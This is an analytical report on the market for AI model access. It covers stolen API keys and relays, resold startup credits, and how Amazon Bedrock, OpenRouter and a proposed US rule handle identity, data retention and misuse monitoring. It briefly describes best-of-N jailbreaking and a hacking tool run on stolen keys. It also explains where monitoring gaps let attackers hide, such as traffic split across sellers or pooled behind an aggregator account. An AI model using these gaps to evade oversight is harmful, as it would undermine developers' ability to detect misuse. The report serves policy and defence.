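Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes malware data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries that someone had posted online in August 2026. Okta, which sells sign-in security, examined the data and found dozens of valid API keys, along with thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one may not need the password or the second login step. Many of these tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts, so the data does not show how many people had lost access to an AI model.

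Someone who steals an API key can use it, sell it, or add it to a pool behind a relay. Buyers of relay access usually receive a password for the relay and never see the stolen keys. They may not know where the access comes from, particularly if the seller has a professional website.

Victims of key theft may pay for attacks on other people as well as for cheap chatbots. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that a seller on a criminal forum was offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen keys supplied by its buyers. The security company Bitsight found the advertisement but could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings across 199 computers. A stolen key does not change how a model responds, although Pogorelec writes that the arrangement sidesteps the models' safety training. The key does hide the attacker, because investigators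 who trace the requests will first reach the company whose key the attacker used.

### Prices, losses and scale

Sysdig's 2025 report gives a rare view of a relay's accounts. The operator charged $30 for 30 days of access. In about four and a half days, customers used 2.2 billion tokens, worth $21,868 by the relay's own count. A reseller paying those prices would have needed nearly 4,800 subscribers at a dollar a day to break even. Eighteen people were using the relay when Sysdig looked, though it presumably had many more subscribers.

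Sysdig estimated the cost at almost $50,000, more than the counter showed, because the counter priced every token as input and output tokens cost more. Sysdig assumed that half of the tokens were output, which is probably too many, since chat programs resend the earlier conversation as input with every message. For Claude 3 Opus, the model that cost the most, Sysdig's method gives about $39,000, but the cost would have been about $18,000 if only one token in ten was output. The true total is probably between the counter's figure and Sysdig's.

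The losses may also have been very uneven. Claude models reached through Amazon made up about four-fifths of the relay's cost estimate, and the relay listed only one Amazon key. If that key handled all the Claude traffic, one customer's charges came to about $18,000, based on the relay's estimate.

The same report's table of what stolen access could cost per month is less reliable, because Sysdig got the numbers by asking ChatGPT. The table includes $583,200 for GPT-4 and almost $13 million for an IBM service.

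Evidence of large losses had improved by 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. They were in finance, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports bills of up to $1 million.

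Okta gives similar examples, with one customer billed $25,000 and another nearly $1 million. Neither company's examples show the typical loss, because firms call in investigators when the damage is serious, and both companies sell security services. The companies' million-dollar figures could even describe the same incident. Victims also lose less than they were charged if a cloud company cancels part of the bill.

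*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google identified a service that sold unlimited use for about $60 a month and believes it ran on stolen keys. Okta found discounts of 70% to 90%, about the same as at Chinese transfer stations. A low price alone therefore doesn't show whether a seller is using stolen keys, shared subscriptions or promotional credits.

### Brokers for unused credits

Cloud companies and AI developers give startups free credits, hoping they will become paying customers. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000, according to Kirk. A startup that cannot spend its credits before they expire has a reason to sell them at almost any price.

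*Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a growing business in buying and reselling surplus API credits. Brokers email founders, and marketplaces list credits for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft services at 30% to 80% off. Some resellers say their discounts come from bulk purchases, but Lenhard thinks developers are very unlikely to give a 40% discount to anyone but their largest customers. One of these resellers publishes a data protection agreement that lists OpenAI and Anthropic as its suppliers, which makes the business look like an authorised aggregator.

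Unlike a stolen key, a brokered one comes from a willing account holder. A startup with surplus credits may have described its business honestly and qualified for them, so a stricter identity check would find nothing wrong. The developer is misled only once the startup lets a stranger use the account. The developer then sees an approved startup sending varied requests, as it would if the startup had launched a popular application.

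A broker that offered access through its own relay instead of handing over keys told Lenhard that its account could spend $100,000 a day. At that rate, even Google's largest startup grant would last three and a half days, so the broker would need more than 100 such grants a year. It may have been exaggerating, or it may have had other sources besides surplus credits.

Some resellers may get credits through fake startups. Okta found one reseller that claimed to use startup credits, and another with nearly 900 active users that hoarded $100 promotional credits from Amazon. Okta also recorded more than 105,000 attempts in a month to sign up for free trials at one AI video company, all from 251 internet addresses. A buyer would struggle to tell an honest startup's leftover credits from those a reseller collected with invented identities.

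Lenhard roughly estimates that sellers were offering tens of millions of credits, presumably measured in dollars. Some sellers may have advertised the same credits in several places, and the advertised credits may not all have sold. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign that the trade had grown beyond occasional swaps between founders.

Credits can be spent only through an account, so anyone who buys a startup's credits has to use the startup's account or pass requests through it. Microsoft's customer agreement, quoted in the company's complaint, prohibits this kind of arrangement. Customers may use the service only for their own business purposes, and may not rent it out, lend it, sublicense it or use it to host services for others without express permission. Kirk writes more generally that buying discounted tokens from grey-market services violates the AI provider's terms.

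The startup also takes on a risk it may not have considered, because Microsoft holds customers responsible for any use by their end users that breaks the agreement. If a broker's customer used the account for hacking or distillation, the requests would appear under the startup's name, and the startup might not know who had sent them.

### Controls and the incentive to use them

Several ordinary security measures would limit the damage from a stolen key. Most depend on the key holder, so they do little when the holder is selling access.

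| Control | Who has to act | Effect on a thief | Effect on a credit broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Cloud offers them; key holder adopts them | A stolen copy soon expires | Little, because the account holder can renew them |
| Spending limit | Seller offers it; key holder sets it | Caps the bill | Little, unless the seller sets the limit |
| List of permitted internet addresses | Key holder | The key fails from anywhere else | Little, because the holder can add the broker |
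| Leak scanning | Key holder, code-hosting site or developer | Shortens the time a leaked key works | None, because nothing has leaked |
| Anomaly detection | Cloud or developer | Can expose a sudden change in use | Can expose the same change, if the startup has a history |

Short-lived credentials help most when someone leaves one in published code, since it may expire before a thief finds it. They help less when malware is on a computer that keeps receiving new ones. The thousands of session tokens in Okta's collection were supposed to expire eventually, but many were still valid when thieves shared them.

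With a daily spending limit, the most a company can lose to a stolen key is the limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. A company that sets a limit of $500 a day and spots the theft after a week loses at most $3,500, whereas an account without a limit could lose $100,000 in one day. The drawback is that a surge in legitimate demand would also hit the limit and could take the company's product offline.

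Key holders have the strongest incentive to apply these controls because they receive the bill. But many are small firms or individual programmers who tend to accept the default settings and may not think about theft until it happens. Microsoft advises customers to replace keys with identity-based sign-in for live applications, but says that keys are the default for most Azure services. Changing that default would protect customers who never read the advice, but would make set-up more complicated for new customers.

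The cloud provider or model developer is in the best position to detect a stolen key because it can compare new requests with the account's history. A retailer that normally spends a few hundred dollars on a cheap model would stand out if it suddenly bought billions of tokens from the most expensive one. But the seller has a mixed financial incentive to react, since it earns revenue from the theft if the customer pays the bill and absorbs the computing cost if the customer disputes the bill or cannot pay.

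Sellers have another reason to act when a theft threatens their reputation, and the size of that threat depends on how the stolen access is used. Storm-2139's users made sexual images of celebrities that carried a hidden label with Microsoft's trademark. Microsoft says it spent months investigating and hired outside lawyers. A thief who quietly sold programming help would embarrass the company much less.

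The company that issues brokered credits has a much clearer financial incentive to stop their resale, because it gave them away to win a customer and ends up supplying computing power to a stranger who paid somebody else. It can issue credits in smaller instalments, check that a startup's use fits the product it described, and look for its own credits on the public marketplaces. Lenhard expects a crackdown as companies pay more attention to costs. For the fake sign-ups, Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device or password manager, and says it has not seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta has an interest in that advice, and passkeys would not stop a genuine startup from reselling its access.

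### Who should bear the loss

By default, the owner of a stolen API key bears the loss. With credit cards, US law limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, so banks and merchants bear most of the cost of fraud and have a strong reason to detect it. A similar rule for API keys would move the loss to the companies best able to notice the theft.

The objection is that customers who no longer pay for a thief's usage might take less care of their keys. Some would use the service heavily and then blame a thief, which a cloud company could find hard to disprove. Unlike most cardholders, business customers can also negotiate their contracts and hire security staff.

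A narrower rule would avoid part of this problem by making the seller responsible only for charges above a default spending limit, unless the customer had chosen to raise it. Suppose a customer usually spends $1,000 a month and the default limit is $5,000. If a thief ran up $100,000 in charges, the customer would owe at most $5,000 and the seller would cover the other $95,000. The seller would probably stop requests at the limit and ask the customer to confirm them. A customer whose product suddenly became popular could raise the limit, but would then accept the risk.

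This rule would not have stopped Storm-2139 from stealing keys, and a careful thief could keep each account below its limit. But the relay would have needed many more stolen keys to serve the same customers. The rule would not stop credit brokers, because no account holder would report the use as unauthorised.

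## Authorised channels: cloud platforms and API aggregators

Unlike thieves and credit brokers, cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and API aggregators such as OpenRouter sell access to a developer's models lawfully. Both require customers to follow the developer's rules, but they differ in how closely they check compliance and in how much the developer learns about the people using its models.

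### Claude through Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and offers models from many developers. Amazon runs the service, but Anthropic is the legal seller of the Claude models on it. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms by using Claude, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Under the August 2025 version of those terms, customers:

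- must follow Anthropic's usage policy, and may use Claude only in countries that Anthropic supports
- may not resell access without Anthropic's approval, or use Claude to train a competing model
- are responsible for everything that happens under their account
- must cooperate if Anthropic asks them to verify who they are and how they use Claude.

Anthropic (2024) had set the same limits on countries and competing models in its terms for Google's cloud platform. The Bedrock terms apply whichever regional policy is in force, so they presumably also exclude the majority-Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic barred in September 2025.

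The customer makes these promises to Anthropic but sends its requests to Amazon. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each model developer delivers its model to AWS, which runs it in accounts the developer cannot access. Bedrock generally does not store prompts and answers or share them with model developers, according to AWS re:Post's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic therefore has little chance of noticing a suspicious customer, even though it has the right to question one.

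Amazon did its own monitoring. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in April 2026 it used software to sort prompts and answers by type of harm and to look for repeated violations. No person read the prompts or answers. Amazon could send developers anonymised statistics, from which Anthropic might have learned that some customers were asking for help with fraud, but not which ones.

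When the software found a likely violation, AWS could email the account holder for an explanation and suspend the account if it got no answer. That is a sensible way to warn a customer whose account has been hijacked. But a dishonest customer could reply with a plausible story, and AWS's rules did not let its staff check the story against the prompts.

### The privacy promise and the safety policy

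Bedrock's privacy promise is one of its main attractions, but it kept Anthropic, which wrote the safety policy, from seeing evidence of misuse. Anthropic would take much of the blame if Claude helped with a serious attack. Amazon could see the traffic but had less at stake, because it sells many developers' models. CNAS points out that the big cloud platforms also host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Amazon still has reasons to act, since a scandal on its platform would damage its reputation, as Storm-2139 threatened to damage Microsoft's.

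Anthropic tried to close this gap in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable, the version on general sale, has extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone who bypasses these safeguards gains much of what Anthropic reserves for approved users of Mythos. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic therefore required that prompts and answers from these models be kept for 30 days, wherever customers buy access.

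At first this ended Amazon's promise for the new models. Customers had to agree that Amazon could send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, whose staff might review them. There was no other setting, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). A security analyst complained in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that "the neutrality is gone". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged in August that retaining data would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

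By autumn Amazon had taken over storing and checking Fable prompts and answers. It keeps them in its own systems for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Under AWS's current abuse rules, software checks all of them, and Amazon's staff may read those that a classifier flags. Customers' objections probably led to the change, although neither company's documentation gives a reason.

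Amazon describes this human review as a condition that some developers set for access to their models, which in effect makes it a flow-down duty. In April Amazon had told customers that nobody would read their prompts, but within months it reserved the right to read some of them because Anthropic required it. A developer with a popular model can evidently make a much larger company monitor how customers use it, though a developer with a less popular model might not have that leverage.

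The new arrangement covers only the Fable models. Amazon keeps nothing from older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses, so it would struggle to detect misuse that develops slowly there. Anthropic also has to trust Amazon's reviewers to apply Anthropic's policy, and AWS's documentation gives no figures on the requests they read or the actions they take.

### Where the records end up

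The same model leaves its records in different places depending on where the customer buys it.

| Route to Claude Fable | Who holds the 30 days of prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Google Cloud | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not stated; customers set retention for each subscription |

Two of these products are available through Amazon. On one, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data as it would for a direct customer, while the other has the opposite arrangement.

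How much traffic a cloud provider keeps can also depend on the developer's wishes. Amazon keeps all traffic to Fable, but only the traffic to OpenAI's models that a classifier has flagged. Google has no such conflict over its Gemini models, because it is both the developer and the cloud provider. Since 18 October 2026, it has required the right to keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days, according to OpenRouter, which resells access to Gemini. Microsoft runs its own content filters on OpenAI's models and lets approved customers loosen them, as the Storm-2139 case showed.

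Keeping prompts for 30 days does little about requests split across several sellers, because each company holds only its own share of the records. Anthropic shares technical indicators with cloud providers, which helps them look for campaigns Anthropic has already found but helps much less with those nobody has noticed.

### Monitoring without reading

Many customers cannot easily accept outside reviewers because strict rules govern who may see their material, such as banks' undisclosed financial information, law firms' privileged documents and drug companies' safety reports. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the records in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company's software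 scans the records for signs of serious misuse and stolen credentials and sends any alert to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

Sending alerts to the customer suits a bank that wants to know whether a thief or one of its own employees is misusing its account. It offers much less protection if the customer is the culprit, because its own staff would receive the alert. Anthropic reduces that risk by choosing which customers are eligible. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable without any stored records, but generally only for their own internal applications. That would normally rule out a reseller, although Anthropic may let some products built on Claude offer the option to their business customers. Anthropic's real-time safeguards still apply, and it can withdraw the arrangement.

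OpenAI chose a different design, Private Safety Processing. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, it too can examine patterns of use on the customer's own infrastructure, but when it finds something suspicious, it sends OpenAI a signal identifying the type of activity, without the prompts or answers. OpenAI could therefore act against a customer that ignored or hid a warning, but it would have to do so without reading the evidence, which would make false alarms harder to correct. OpenAI said in *Our commitment to zero data retention* that it planned to begin introducing the system in September.

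### A model through OpenRouter

OpenRouter (2026) says it handles more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. In August 2026 it announced that it was joining Stripe, which already processed its card payments, and said its product would not change.

Opening an OpenRouter account requires much less information than opening a bank account. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), a new user may have to give an email address or other contact details, and can buy up to $25,000 of credits at a time by card or with cryptocurrency. The terms do not require every user to prove their identity, though OpenRouter can later ask for more information to confirm that a user is complying with a developer's terms. Stripe has long experience of checking businesses that take payments, but the announcement included no new identity checks for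 OpenRouter's users.

OpenRouter's terms exclude the same customers as the developers' terms. Users may not access a model from a country its developer does not serve or on behalf of an organisation the developer bars, use a proxy to get round these restrictions, or resell API access. A firm that builds an application on OpenRouter must hold its own customers to the developer's terms, which is also a flow-down duty. But every party in the chain can meet this duty with a promise, and the developer has no contract with the end user.

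OpenRouter also tries to tell the developer which country each request came from, but acknowledges that it sometimes gets this wrong. A request sent through a relay in Singapore would presumably be recorded as coming from Singapore. Even if the country were correct, Anthropic could not tell from it whether a Singapore company has a Chinese owner, and its 2025 rule depends on ownership.

By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts or answers, though customers can let it use them in return for a 1% discount. It does log details of each request, such as its length and how long the model took to answer, and does not delete these logs at a customer's request. It therefore knows which account sent a request but usually not what the request contained. The developer, or the cloud platform that ran the model, may have the contents but not the customer's name, so connecting a harmful prompt to a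 person requires matching the two records.

OpenRouter has no general duty to help with that, as CNAS noted, and its contracts limit what it can volunteer. Its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) makes a business customer's prompts, answers, usage and employees' internet addresses confidential, and generally allows OpenRouter to disclose them only with the customer's consent or when the law requires it. The US Stored Communications Act also restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. It has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unsettled whether that would cover routine sharing across the industry.

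A developer can still get a customer cut off by reporting an abusive request to OpenRouter, which can find and suspend the account without revealing whose it is. OpenRouter's terms allow suspension whenever a developer asks for it. This arrangement protects the customer's privacy, but the developer has to trust OpenRouter to find the right account, and would not recognise the same person if they used another aggregator.

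CNAS's view that aggregators have no formal relationship with developers seems too strong for OpenRouter, which says it has special agreements with some model providers about how those providers handle data. CNAS also notes that aggregators need continued access to American models. OpenRouter could lose far more from a break with Anthropic than from suspending one busy customer, but it has less reason to look for misuse that Anthropic has not noticed.

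Customers can also connect their own key from a developer or cloud platform. Requests then come from the customer's account, which restores the identity information that an aggregator normally hides. Requiring this for the most capable models would remove much of the problem, but customers would lose the single account and single bill that attract them to aggregators.

### What OpenRouter changed in 2026

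OpenRouter tightened several rules in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Terms of Service*, a record of changes to the contract. By the middle of the year, users had to report stolen credentials promptly, and OpenRouter could suspend a key to protect itself or others. On 1 September, it raised the minimum age from 13 to 18.

OpenRouter planned to start screening every request for child sexual abuse material on 27 October, including requests from customers who had chosen not to have their data stored. It may keep suspected material for review and report it. Amazon also screens for such material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images even for customers with a no-storage agreement. US law requires these companies to report apparent child abuse material, but no comparable duty applies to distillation or hacking requests.

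An aggregator can evidently inspect traffic as it passes through without keeping all of it. Hacking requests are harder to recognise than known illegal images, because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals. But aggregators have the technical access, and companies with strong privacy promises made exceptions to those promises where the law required it.

Customers' own choices affect how much monitoring their requests get. OpenRouter can send a request to any of several hosts, which have different rules on storing data. Limiting requests to hosts that store nothing is a reasonable precaution for a law firm, but any customer can do it. When Google's new rule took effect in October, OpenRouter set different defaults for customers who had made that choice. Requests from enterprise accounts don't go to hosts that keep data for safety purposes unless the customer opts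 in, while other customers' requests can go to those hosts unless they opt out.

The two routes compare as follows:

| Question | Claude through Amazon Bedrock | A model through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check identity? | Amazon holds the account; Anthropic may ask for verification | OpenRouter holds contact and payment details and may ask for more |
| Who is excluded? | Users in countries Anthropic does not support; presumably companies its ownership rule bars | Users and organisations that the model's developer excludes |
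| Who looks for misuse? | Amazon's software, and its staff for flagged Fable requests | Mainly the developer or host; OpenRouter screens for child abuse material |
| What does the seller store? | Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days; none from older Claude models | Usage records; prompts only by choice or for safety exceptions |
| What does the developer learn? | No prompts or answers | Prompts, if it runs the model itself, and an approximate country |

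### Models with restricted access

Some restricted models are available through clouds, but only to customers the developer has approved. When Mythos 5 launched in June 2026, approved customers could use it on Bedrock if they accepted the same data sharing as Fable's users. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still limits all three versions of Mythos to approved partners. Fable is on general sale through Anthropic and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and the list of outlets includes no aggregator.

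An aggregator that resold Fable would still be subject to the 30-day rule, because Anthropic's policies "follow the model". But the stored requests would belong to one account serving many users, so an attacker trying hundreds of versions of a prompt would be harder to tell apart from hundreds of people asking similar questions.

Since 1 September 2026, members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme have had to sign in with a hardware passkey to use its most advanced cybersecurity models. A hardware passkey is a small device that is harder for a thief to copy than an API key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that customers can't fully automate their use of these models as a result. That inconveniences legitimate security teams, but makes the models very difficult to resell through an aggregator's shared key.

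Selling through a cloud platform adds a step when a developer has to withdraw a model, as Anthropic found during the June 2026 export order. A developer that sells through many intermediaries would need each of them to act.

### The case for these sellers, and the evidence of harm

Bedrock's terms for Claude are for businesses, and many of the customers that want strict privacy are banks, insurers and law firms that already answer to regulators. Anthropic's consultations on the new safeguards included every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Such firms are unlikely to run distillation campaigns. If privacy rules kept them from using a model through a cloud, they would lose a useful tool with no gain in safety.

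Aggregators let a small company compare hundreds of models, switch when another becomes cheaper, and keep working when one provider has an outage. That makes it easier for new developers to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The aggregator OpenRouter also requires written approval before customers test ways of defeating a model's safeguards, and says its monitoring systems will flag those who test without it.

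There is little evidence that authorised sellers have caused harm. Anthropic said that the proxy networks behind the February 2026 distillation allegations used accounts on cloud platforms as well as its own API, but it did not say how many of the 16 million exchanges went through each. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes LLMjacking on Bedrock, but criminals can also hijack the accounts of customers who buy directly from the developer.

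There is even less evidence about aggregators. The most specific allegation is OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek employees used third-party routers, but the published accounts do not identify the routers. CNAS explains convincingly how a campaign could hide behind an aggregator, but it does not document a case in which OpenRouter knowingly or carelessly let one through.

The scarcity of evidence of misuse through these channels is only mildly reassuring, because developers cannot count misuse they do not see. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. If Amazon and OpenRouter published how many accounts they suspend, which developers' models those accounts used, and whether the developer or the seller noticed the misuse first, outsiders could begin to judge whether these sellers attract little abuse or fail to detect it.

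## The US identity rule proposed for cloud providers and their resellers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign companies that resell their services, to identify their foreign customers. The proposal never took effect, but it set out in full how the duty would flow down from providers to resellers. The duty can therefore be traced along a chain of sellers to the point where the end user would no longer have been identified.

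The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), grew out of a problem with hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack, and move to new ones before investigators can get the records. If they rent through a foreign reseller, there may be no record of who they are. President Trump ordered identity checks on 19 January 2021. President Biden's order on AI, of 30 October 2023, added the duties about foreign resellers and about customers who train large models.

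### Which services counted

The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", which is rented computing. A service counted if it provided processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and let the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A rented server met both conditions, even if it was a free trial or part of a shared machine.

BIS also listed proxy services, systems that look up web addresses, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain companies, replied that customers cannot install software on any of these, so the examples contradicted the definition. The coalition seems to be right about the wording, because if storing and passing on a customer's data were enough, email would count as infrastructure too.

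The proposed rule would have imposed duties on any American company selling cloud services, including resellers, but not on American companies' foreign subsidiaries. It would have covered only services that were American-owned or run in the United States. The servers that INF Tech rented in Jakarta used Nvidia chips, but the proposal would not have covered them because they belonged to an Indonesian company and were located in Indonesia.

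### Identifying customers and their owners

The proposed rule required each provider to write and follow a customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider had to obtain a name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and find out where the customer would use the service. It also had to record the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account. BIS did not require national identity numbers because it judged collecting them burdensome and unnecessary.

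The provider could check these details with documents or in other ways, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If it could not, it had to follow a plan made in advance for refusing, restricting or closing the account. It had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

For a company, the provider would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, defined as individuals who owned or controlled at least 25% of it or exercised "substantial control". A firm with five equal partners would have had no 25% owner, so the provider would have had to identify only the partners with substantial control, a term on which BIS was still asking for comments. The programme would have recorded foreign owners without excluding anyone. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule bars majority-Chinese-owned companies but does not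 require every customer to name its owners.

The proposed rule would not have required providers to verify American customers whose owners were also American, and it counted anyone located in the United States as American. A front company in Florida with an American owner would have faced no further identity checks once the provider had made reasonable enquiries. If the company passed the servers on to someone in China, it would legally have become a reseller with duties of its own, but it would have been unlikely to report itself.

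### The reseller clause

Foreign resellers are harder for the US government to reach, so BIS worked through their American suppliers. A provider could sell only to foreign resellers that ran an identification programme of the same standard. It had to:

- obtain each reseller's written programme, and give it to Commerce within ten days of a request
- collect details of how the reseller verified customers, kept track of changes in their ownership, and looked for hacking and large training runs
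- collect the number of the reseller's customers, and find out what it planned to do about any foreign customers it had not verified
- certify all this to Commerce once a year.

That list does not include the names of the reseller's customers. The reseller would have kept them, and the provider would have routinely received them only in reports of large training runs. This would have solved only half of BIS's original problem. Although a record of the hacker would have existed, it would have been in another country, and investigators would still have needed the reseller or a foreign government to hand it over.

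If a provider had evidence that a reseller was not running its programme, or was not making good-faith efforts to prevent hacking, the proposed rule required it to "take steps to close" the reseller's account and report any hacking it had found. The provider then had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of malicious use. BIS's introduction to the proposal instead required termination within 30 days of the evidence and did not mention a chance to fix the problem. This left it unclear whether a provider could keep a reseller that had repaired its programme in three weeks.

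Liability would have fallen mainly on the American provider, which would have broken the rule by continuing to deal with a reseller that had no proper programme. The maximum civil penalty would have been the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, or up to $10 million for a $5 million reseller contract. The listed violations did not require knowledge, so a provider deceived by its reseller might still have had to pay. Criminal penalties, of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, would have required a wilful violation.

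The proposal also addressed foreign resellers directly and set penalties for "any person" who broke it. In practice, a reseller abroad would have had more reason to fear losing its supplier than a US fine.

### Training runs, and the power to cut customers off

The proposed rule also required providers to report foreign customers who were training, or might be training, a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report had to name the customer and its owners, and give the expected amount of computation, the dates, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the model's weights. BIS left the size threshold to be set later. A transaction could be reportable without a cash sale. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign company partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model.

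The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that providers cannot see what customers run on their servers and would have to rely on what customers told them. This argument is good for small customers but weaker for the largest runs, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, because the provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long. The provider might still be unable to tell whether the customer was training a model or running one.

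The proposed rule gave resellers 15 days to report to their American provider, starting from the transaction or from when they learned of it. The provider had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction itself. A reseller that discovered two months into a contract what its customer was doing could therefore report on time after its provider's deadline had passed.

Reporting a training run would not have stopped it. To do that, the commerce secretary would have needed a separate power to impose "special measures" on hackers, on people who sold them American cloud services, or on a country with a significant number of either. The secretary could have forbidden providers to open or keep accounts for these targets, including reseller accounts. Each measure would have lapsed after a year unless the secretary extended it.

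Delays would have limited this power. In its introduction, BIS said that a measure would take effect after 30 days, but the regulation itself gave providers at least 180 days before they had to act. Either delay would be long enough for a hacker to move to other servers. The power would have worked better against an established reseller, which cannot easily abandon its customers and its name.

### Three sellers and an end user

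Suppose an American cloud company sells to a reseller in Singapore, which sells to a smaller reseller in Malaysia, which rents the servers to the end user.

| Company | Whom it would have had to identify | What it would have had to pass up the chain |
|---|---|---|
| American provider | The Singapore reseller and its owners | Yearly certifications to Commerce |
| Singapore reseller | The Malaysian reseller and its owners | Details of its programme, and reports of training runs |
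| Malaysian reseller | The end user, if the duty reached this far | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the duty extends to the third seller, the Malaysian company. The proposal defined a foreign reseller as any foreign person who opened an account to provide the service to somebody else, and the company fits that definition. The American provider was responsible for any foreign reseller it would "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" to resell its services, and that wording could cover a company two steps away.

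The programme that the Singapore company would have had to adopt covered only verification, record-keeping and periodic review. Only American providers would have had to require their resellers to adopt the same programme. If the Singapore company had sold to another reseller, the American provider would have been responsible for a company with which it had no contract, and it is unclear whether the Singapore company would have had to help.

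The yearly form might at least have shown Commerce that another seller existed. It asked for a list of foreign resellers, and the provider had to submit the same form for each of its resellers, so the Singapore company would apparently have had to list the Malaysian one. One sentence requiring each reseller to bind the next would have removed the doubt.

A clear duty at every step would have done little to stop a colluding reseller, which the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly was. Such a reseller could have submitted a well-written identification programme and then ignored it.

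### Access to a model through its API

Customers who send questions to Claude use software that Anthropic has chosen and installed. They cannot put their own operating system or programs on the server, so the service does not meet the second condition of BIS's definition. The same is true of an API aggregator, however many models it offers. The coalition wanted BIS to confirm that a company that rents servers to build any kind of application does not become a reseller of servers. Under that reading, the proposal would have imposed no identity checks on the ordinary sale of model access.

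The proposed rule could still have covered parts of the trade indirectly. A customer who reaches Claude through a large cloud platform often holds a general account that can also rent servers, so the platform would have had to identify that customer. The American hosts of the 304 relays that Team Cymru studied would have had to identify any foreign customer who rented those servers. Investigators could then have learned who operated a relay, but not who its thousands of users were.

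BIS's inclusion of proxy services could have extended the rule's reach. Some sponsors of relay software sell connections through household internet lines, and an American company selling these to foreigners would have had to check the buyers' identities. But the coalition had better grounds for challenging this part of the definition than any other.

### What industry said

BIS had asked for ideas in 2021 and received 21 comments, most of which accepted identity checks in principle. Some commenters wanted the rule to be as broad as possible. The Motion Picture Association, whose members have an interest in tracing online pirates, argued that web hosting and domain name registration should count as infrastructure.

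The coalition's 2024 comments make the fullest case against the rule. The coalition pointed out that providers would have to check every customer to be sure who is not foreign, and that people would have to give up some of their privacy to buy privacy services. It wrote that the government should not require everyone to "get a license to use the Internet".

The two sides' cost estimates were far apart:

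| | BIS | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | 25 to 1,837 | Possibly more than 17,000 |
| Time to check one customer | 20 minutes | 31 to 210 days |
| Cost of checking one customer | $39 | $500 to $4,500 |

For a provider with 10,000 foreign customers, the cost would be $390,000 on BIS's figures and between $5 million and $45 million on the coalition's. The coalition took its figures from a survey of banks, whose reviews probably go much further than BIS's short list. Twenty minutes seems enough to check an individual with a passport, but too little for a company with several layers of foreign owners. BIS noted in its announcement of the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), that other industries already had similar KYC requirements, but that doesn't show what such checks would cost a small hosting company.

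The coalition's strongest evidence came from a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security. In September 2023 the committee concluded that identity checks would be "unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies. The Storm-2139 case supports the first conclusion, because the group used stolen accounts and checking customers' identities at signup would not have stopped it.

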